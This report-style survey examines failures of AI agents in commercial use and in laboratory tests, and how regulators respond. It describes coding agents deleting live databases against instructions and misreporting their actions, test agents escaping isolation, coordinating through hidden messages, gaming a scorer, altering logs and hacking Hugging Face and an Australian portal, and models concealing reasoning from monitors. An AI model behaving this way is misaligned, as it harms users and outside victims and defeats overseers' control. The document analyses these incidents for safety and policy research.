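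A sponsor's interest can influence the questions, definitions and headline, although it does not by itself make a result false. Gravitee found a shortage of agent management, and JumpCloud found a shortage of access controls. The move away from advance approval that JumpCloud reports is still plausible, because coding agents have also shifted toward auto-approve and automated action checks, but the size of the change across businesses remains uncertain. Pan and colleagues plan to audit deployed systems directly, which could provide evidence of how often people intervene that doesn't depend on companies' own reports.

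## Failures of agents in commercial use

Vendors' surveys count incidents without describing them. Public accounts of individual failures are more informative, because users often post the agent's output and the company involved sometimes confirms what happened. These accounts can show which safeguard failed and why, but not how often agents fail.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of executive contacts from an app it was helping Jason Lemkin build. Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that the agent had a task that seemed to need a database change and the credentials to make one. The only restriction was a written instruction, which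 nothing enforced.

Lemkin discovered the loss when he returned to the project, too late to prevent it. The agent misreported what it had done and told him the deletion was irreversible. He seems to have believed this, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The chief executive apologised, and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists separate development and live databases and safer rollbacks among the company's fixes.

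Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could explain the deletion. They rebuilt the incident offline and gave agents a bug to fix. The tests for checking the fix used the live database, so running them would wipe the data. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs. In a second version, identical except that the tests used a temporary database, the data survived all 15 runs. The result suggests that separating the databases would have done more to prevent the deletion than repeating the instruction.

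### Permissions broader than the task

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a cost-management service went down for 13 hours, mainly in China. The Decoder attributes this account to the *Financial Times*, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter.

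Amazon disputes that its AI tools caused a 13-hour AWS outage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blamed user error and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Kiro, the agent involved, normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was running with an engineer's permissions, which were broader than Amazon intended. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Whether the cause was user error or the AI tool, Amazon lacked effective control, because the agent could make a change without the usual approvals.

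An agent can also find permissions that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, the Cursor editor's agent was doing a routine task for the start-up PocketOS when it came across an access key in the company's code. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) recounts that the agent used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and the backups. Nobody could have read the commands and reacted in nine seconds. Even a slower deletion may not help much. In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). At that speed, a user who took ten seconds to press stop would lose about 4,700 files.

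Backups that the agent cannot reach limit the damage, but only if they are complete. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, the same mistake as in the online shop example. The agent reported the error itself, but the backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

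### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent followed this instruction for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her much larger main inbox, and it began deleting emails without asking.

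The size of the inbox probably mattered. A model can work from only a limited amount of text, so OpenClaw condenses earlier text in long sessions, which is called context compaction. Yue thinks her instruction got lost during compaction. She had already tried to make the agent cautious, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

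Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still running, but the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect. She ran to the computer and ended every process on it, as a screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, and it is unclear whether Yue got them back. A stop command typed into a conversation may be just another instruction for the model to interpret, whereas ending the process works whatever the model does.

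### Work that nobody checked

An agent's failure can go unnoticed for months. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small set of development data. The agent did not check how much data there was or what the services cost. It chose a database meant for large companies, at $375 a month, and duplicated services that already existed. The developer could have stopped the spending at any time but only found out about it six months later, from a bill for $2,400. The right setup would have cost about $30.

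Clear public examples of someone approving a harmful action without reading it are harder to find. This is only weak evidence that such approvals are rare, since people may not want to publicise their own carelessness, or may blame the agent instead. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so careless approval probably contributes to more failures than public accounts suggest.

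### Hostile content

Prompt injection dominates security research but rarely appears in reports of actual harm. Wang and colleagues found it in 76 of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but in only two of 72 incidents that harmed somebody outside a test. Sixty-two of those 72 incidents involved no attacker.

Because of a well-known 2025 flaw, a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies the attack as a demonstration because no customer is known to have suffered harm.

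The low number of real cases may mean that defences work or that criminals have easier methods. The number may also be low because victims soon notice a deleted database but may never learn that an agent sent a copy of a file to an outsider.

### Which part of oversight failed

The table applies Passi and Singh's four components of oversight to five of these cases.

| Case | Main cause | Components that failed |
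|---|---|---|
| Replit | Instruction ignored, with access to the live database | Control: nothing enforced the freeze. Knowledge: the user did not know he could undo the deletion |
| Amazon's Kiro | Permissions too broad | Control: the agent could act without the usual two approvals |
| PocketOS | Permissions too broad | Control: the agent could use a key it had found. Intervention: the deletion took seconds and included the backups |
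| OpenClaw | Instruction lost | Knowledge: the test inbox gave a misleading picture. Control: only the instruction required approval. Intervention: stop commands had no effect |
| Cloud services bill | Nobody checked the work | Observation: the developer did not see the cost for six months |

Control failed in four of the five cases, and better permissions would probably have prevented all four. But permissions help only if people understand what they cover. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, a safeguard existed but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. One user's safety rules, for example, loaded only when Claude Code opened files with a particular tool. The agent edited files another way, so the rules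 never applied, and a corrupted file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

In five more episodes, people relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. A safeguard that the user had understood correctly failed in only three episodes. One Gemini CLI user had set 14 rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that they were active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch of the code.

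People noticed the problem during the action in nine episodes, soon afterwards in five, and only after damage occurred in 16. Nobody noticed beforehand, partly because of how Yan chose the cases. Users who spot a dangerous command and refuse it have little reason to complain publicly.

Attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing but tried to reverse its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work. One researcher chose and classified all the episodes, favouring well-documented ones, so they show how control can fail but not how often each kind of failure occurs.

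Wang and colleagues also tested some remedies on their rebuilt incidents. When the agent had to get a simulated user's confirmation, none of the five models caused harm. But this user approved only actions that the task called for, which real people do not manage. Warning the agent about the danger and its consequence in a note after each tool result also reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for one of them. A note of the same length that did not mention the danger left most of the harm in place. A company must therefore know about a danger before it can write a useful warning.

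### How researchers count incidents

Several groups have tried to count failures systematically. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for reports of failures and compare each one with the most detailed source available. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and merged reports of the same event. Al Hasan and Biswas examined complaints on GitHub, where developers report software faults. They used AI models to narrow down the complaints and people to confirm those that remained.

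Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, examined posts on X that contained screenshots or shared conversations, looking for evidence of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' intentions. One AI model discarded about 95% of the posts, and another scored the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers kept those that scored at least 5 and merged the duplicates.

| Study | Material | Result |
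|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 253 reported incidents, January 2025 to October 2026 | 199 met the criteria, of which 72 caused harm outside a test |
| Kumar and colleagues | 602 candidate records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026 | 487 separate records, 184 with actual harm |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16,586 complaints on GitHub | 547 confirmed failures, 170 involving data loss |
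| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 3.4 million posts on X, October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 incidents |

The totals are not comparable because each study counts something different. Kumar and colleagues include flaws that researchers disclosed before anyone was harmed, and only five of their 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations involve actual harm. Of the 698 incidents from X, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, and most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. Some collections also mix deployed agents with agents under test. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases, 18 of them from METR's own tests.

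Some of the evidence also comes from sources with a commercial interest in security. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Cyera, which sells data security, published *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker.

Individual records can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, date or model name. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data. Goldman (2026) reported the deletion of Yue's entire email inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion.

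Agents are sometimes blamed for failures they didn't cause. Tom's Hardware covered the loss of a finished Swedish television season in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but the broadcaster's own investigation, cited by Wang and colleagues, attributed the loss to human error.

### The missing denominator

None of these studies can show how often agents fail, because they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, and nobody outside the companies knows the total number of runs. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry therefore cannot be used to estimate failure rates or compare vendors.

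Without that number, a rising count is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 in their first month and 319 in their last, 4.9 times as many. Their organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, now runs a Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

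Counts like these can rise even while agents become safer. In the following invented example, one run in 1,000 contains a hidden danger, such as a test that uses a live database. From the first year to the second, agents become half as likely to cause harm when they meet such a danger, but companies run them 20 times as often and people report a larger share of the failures.

| | First year | Second year |
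|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Runs with a hidden danger | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of harm in such a run | 20% | 10% |
| Harmful incidents | 200 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per million runs | 200 | 100 |
| Share that people report | 5% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 200 |

The number of harmful incidents rises tenfold even though the rate per run halves, and the number of reported incidents rises twentyfold. A company can use the rate to judge how risky its next run is. A regulator also needs the total, because 2,000 incidents harm more people and take more work to investigate than 200.

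Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether growing attention could explain the increase in incidents. Over the same period, posts discussing this kind of behaviour rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI 1.3-fold, so general interest alone probably does not explain it. But neither figure measures how much people used agents. The number of Claude Code users doubled in early 2026 alone, and each user may also have run more agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that more use, or more people posting good evidence, could explain some of the rise.

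Selection affects severity as well as frequency. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of their confirmed failures as high or critical. In the ordinary coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers lost only time and trust in about 90% of the episodes in which they objected. The two teams used different severity scales, but a gap this large probably also arises because people seldom file public complaints about small mistakes.

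The way records are selected can make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involve actual harm, compared with 8% for agents that need approval. This gap is weak evidence that handing over control increases risk, because nearly all the records about agents that need approval come from researchers reporting flaws or demonstrating attacks, which seldom harm anyone. Only two records describe such agents failing or facing attack in real use, which is too few for a fair comparison.

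The rebuilt incidents partly solve this problem, because Wang and colleagues know how many times they ran each one. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. Newer models may do better. On 63 of the incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, while the other five ranged from 15% to 35%. These are failure rates for runs that contain a known danger, so they correspond to the 20% and 10% in the example. They do not measure how often an agent encounters such a danger in ordinary work.

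Makers of driverless cars can report crashes per mile because they record every mile. Agent developers and the companies that run agents could publish a similar rate, such as unauthorised deletions per million runs. They would also need to record near misses, because the news rarely covers a safeguard that stops a deletion. In 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources do not mention whether any safeguard worked.

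## Agents that escaped control inside AI laboratories

The coding agents that wiped customers' databases used access that people had given them or left within reach. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No customer was running these agents, and they lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its products.

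### What the agents were doing

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach the same internal service that supplied software, and weaknesses in that service let them contact each other and the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6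 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden answers without doing the hacking the tasks called for. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

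### Seventy days from the first message to disclosure

OpenAI's technical report gives dates for many of the warning signs. The table lists these dates alongside the date Hugging Face went public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents | 0 |
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees an agent using these messages and reaching the internet | About 14 |
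| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the shared service fails | 54 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 56 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 68 |
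| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the intrusion | 70 |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face told the public about it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

Two weeks before the break-in, staff responding to the alert of 27 June traced the activity to the hacking test and found that agents were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other systems. But the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed two days later. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

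People at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong and had the means to stop it, but the information did not reach those who needed it. A better alarm alone would not have fixed this, because in June an alarm went off and staff let the test continue.

Stopping the agents also took time. The alert came shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, and an agent created a new administrator account nearly five hours later. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

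OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and actions and pages staff about the most serious problems. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Half an hour can be too long. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its servers.

An earlier alert would help more. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for and had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. The monitor may not catch a different kind of failure as early.

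### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and focused on the last week. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes.

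The three researchers could therefore examine the agents' behaviour closely, but they did not investigate why staff had missed or dismissed the early signs. OpenAI is the only source for its account of what its employees knew. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings, although they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

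The three researchers also had too much material to read themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers do not think this agent deceived them but cannot confirm it.

Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made some of their recorded actions differ from what they actually did. All the changes they saw were small, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. Anyone investigating a future case would need a log that the agent cannot edit, because they may otherwise miss the failure.

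OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly it told them to leave other companies' systems alone (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents to establish which models were involved and which safeguards were active.

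### Disclosures from other laboratories

Other cases soon came to light. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents at four companies between July and September.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What its agents did | How the case became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Hacked three organisations | Anthropic reviewed its past tests |
| 5 August | Meta | Hacked one company | Meta disclosed it |
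| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies in May | Google confirmed it after a newspaper's inquiry |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Used several US government websites in unexpected ways | OpenAI disclosed it |

These cases vary in seriousness. OpenAI's models read public information on the US government websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company found no evidence that they had compromised anything. On the same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

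Anthropic, Meta and Google all used tests run by the same security start-up, Irregular, so their incidents are not fully independent. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model internet access, and Irregular linked the case to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Irregular's mistakes may therefore account for several entries in the table.

Anthropic reported finding its three cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one case per 47,000 runs. Most incident reports do not include such a figure. The rate does not apply to customers' agents, which are seldom told to hack anything. Anthropic had told its models to break into another machine on the network in a fictional scenario, so they may have treated a real organisation as part of the exercise.

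The Australian case is harder to explain that way, because the agent's task was ordinary research. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government found that the agent had not accessed personal information. Like the agents in the Hugging Face case, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards.

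News of the breach travelled slowly on both sides:

- The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past runs.
- OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, after another 29 days.
- The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.
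- The prime minister announced it on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the victim had not noticed the intrusion either. An agency cannot report an incident it does not know about, which limits what any legal duty to report can achieve. Google took even longer, disclosing its agents' hacks at least 110 days after they happened.

OpenAI changed its plans as the cases accumulated. By late August it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 26 September it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. These decisions show that a developer can hold back a model at considerable cost, although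 the first pause came only after agents had harmed another company.

### Misaligned goals or corporate negligence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better safeguards may then stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is.

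Tucker and colleagues reject this emphasis. They see the attack as the predictable result of how OpenAI set up its tests. They object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it wants, since a model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and input. They suspect that alarming disclosures also serve as advertising for powerful models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins made a similar complaint about OpenAI's first announcement.

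A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

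Much of the record supports the charge of negligence. OpenAI gave agents tasks with no known solution, and the agents rarely gave up. It had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. Its staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, let a suspicious test continue in June and resumed testing in July without understanding what had happened. OpenAI's own chronology shows that some staff knew before the attack that agents were misbehaving, but it does not show that anyone knew Hugging Face was involved before 20 July.

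The suspicion that companies use these incidents as advertising fits the evidence less well. Google confirmed its incidents only after a journalist asked, and OpenAI took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Companies seeking publicity would have had little reason to wait.

Negligence also does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. If they had simply taken the easiest route to a fixed goal, each should have worked on its own task. Instead, some worked together to deceive the scoring program, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. The sacrifice was often small, because the organisers looked for agents with little of their working budget left. Even so, messages from other agents had redirected the agents that made these sacrifices from the work OpenAI assigned.

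Hundreds of OpenAI's agents were following messages that OpenAI had neither written nor approved, which is a control problem whether or not agents have motives. Tucker and colleagues could reply that the messages were just more input, and that input shapes what a model does, but that explanation is no more reassuring about control. Vaid's experiments found the same weakness on a smaller scale, when agents copied a teammate's cheating.

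Agents in the same environment also behaved differently. During the main attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, but a few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The permissive environment allowed the attack, but differences in what each agent had read, or in how its model had learned to respond, must also have affected which agents took part.

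Both accounts can be true of OpenAI's training. The company's review found that attempts to probe systems beyond the limits of the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training sometimes rewarded these attempts. The panel would call the result a misaligned goal, while Tucker and colleagues would call it the product of a corporate decision. The panel's own brief, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, attributes such behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

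Negligence best explains why the attack could happen and why it lasted so long, while misalignment helps explain why so many agents attacked a company unrelated to their assignment. The accounts disagree most about what would happen at a more careful company. If negligence was nearly the whole problem, such incidents should become rare once laboratories isolate and monitor their tests properly. But if misaligned goals matter as much as the panel fears, stronger models will keep finding ways around good defences. Cotra takes the second view, telling Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle". The 2026 incidents cannot settle this because the defences that failed were poor.

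### What carries over to deployed agents

The model that drove the attack was not for sale, but some of its differences from public products are small. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced part of the attack and copied some private data into a public dataset, although OpenAI had configured them with fewer safeguards than its customers get. Agents running a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product line, broke back into the company's systems on 19 July. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

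Some of this behaviour has also appeared outside laboratories. The Cursor agent that destroyed PocketOS's database used an access key it had come across during a routine task, much as OpenAI's agents used credentials they found online. The Cursor agent acted alone and did its damage within seconds, so an agent can be dangerous without a large group or days of persistence.

Slow detection probably carries over too, especially when an agent harms somebody other than its user, because the user may see nothing wrong. OpenAI has a security team and its own monitoring tools, but it still learned about the Hugging Face incident after the victim did. A small business with neither would probably depend on its supplier or the victim to tell it.

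An attack on this scale is much less likely in customers' deployments, because few customers combine all the conditions present in this case. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, ordered them to hack software, allowed some to reason for far longer than its products do, and used a model trained for persistence and teamwork. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

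Product safeguards would also have made the attack smaller. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions in its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. With the same reduction, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. There might have been none, because many agents joined only after reading messages from others.

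OpenAI also ran its automated action check on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But these were flagrant cases, and the same check missed most of the out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests. It may therefore flag an attack on another company but miss an agent deleting a colleague's files.

A company could search its records of customer use, as Anthropic searched its test runs, to find out how often customers' agents do anything similar.

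### Models that may never leave the laboratory

The difference between tested and deployed agents may grow if companies stop releasing their strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control.

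Monitoring depends on what a model writes down. Mills's sources described advanced models that showed less of their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. If they are right, the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident could become less useful as models improve. Some insiders believe researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

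The sources are anonymous, and the report includes no test results that outsiders could check. It also does not establish how many employees share these doubts or how often the models escape control. But the people quoted are closer to the models than any outside critic, and the companies did not dispute the account in their replies. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might slow down or hold back.

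Keeping a model inside the company would protect customers from its mistakes, but not necessarily anyone else. Anthropic likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and the Australian government, neither of which was using them.

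## How fast rules arrive and how many people enforce them

On 2 August 2026, 22 days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules for the models behind AI agents. The rules came from a two-year-old law and had already applied for a year. The US federal government has no comparable law, and California officials concluded that their state's new AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Some of these gaps result from slow law-making, and others from governments' choices.

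### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into products, including agents. Developers must document these models, and those with the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Separate duties cover high-risk AI systems, which either work in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

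The duties start in stages, as EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, explains.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin, without enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
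| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products begin (originally 2 August 2027) |

For a year, developers of general-purpose models had to comply with the rules, but the European Commission could not fine them or order changes. The Commission says its AI Office used that year to collect information and discuss compliance with the developers of the most advanced models, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice.

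The main high-risk duties were due to start on the same day as the enforcement powers, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them by 16 months. The EU adopted the law on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the law's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

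One rule relevant to agents did start in August, and it is meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Agent Index had found no documentation of whether 21 of its 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI, so the rule addresses a gap.

### What Article 14 requires, and which agents escape it

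Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
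- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

These abilities overlap closely with Passi and Singh's four components of oversight. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so an agent that works mostly alone could comply. But because oversight measures must suit the system's autonomy, a regulator could argue that such an agent also needs limits set beforehand.

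An agent falls under Article 14 if its intended purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. If a recruitment agency uses one agent to repair its website and another to rank job applicants, only the ranking agent is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do only narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents into folders, unless they profile people.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If the agency tells its website agent to rank applicants as well, it gives the agent a high-risk purpose that the developer may not have intended. The agency can then take on the developer's legal duties, perhaps without realising it, and could hardly fulfil them without knowing how the agent works.

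Article 14 does not apply to most coding agents, browser agents and email assistants. None of the five commercial failures examined earlier, from Replit's deleted database to the $2,400 cloud bill, appears to involve a high-risk system. Amazon's Kiro comes closest, because the high-risk list includes critical digital infrastructure, but only AI that serves as a safety component counts. The high-risk duties would probably not have covered any of these cases even if they had started on time.

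Agents under test mostly escape too, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market.

### The United States

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to override state AI laws, according to *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the California governor's office. The governor is a political opponent of the president, but Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026) also describes federal moves to preempt state oversight. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California's law has stayed in force.

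That law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models they never release, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

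AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

These state laws do not cover the ordinary failures of deployed agents. If an agent deletes a shop's customer orders, SB 53 does not require the shop to report the loss.

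### Britain and China

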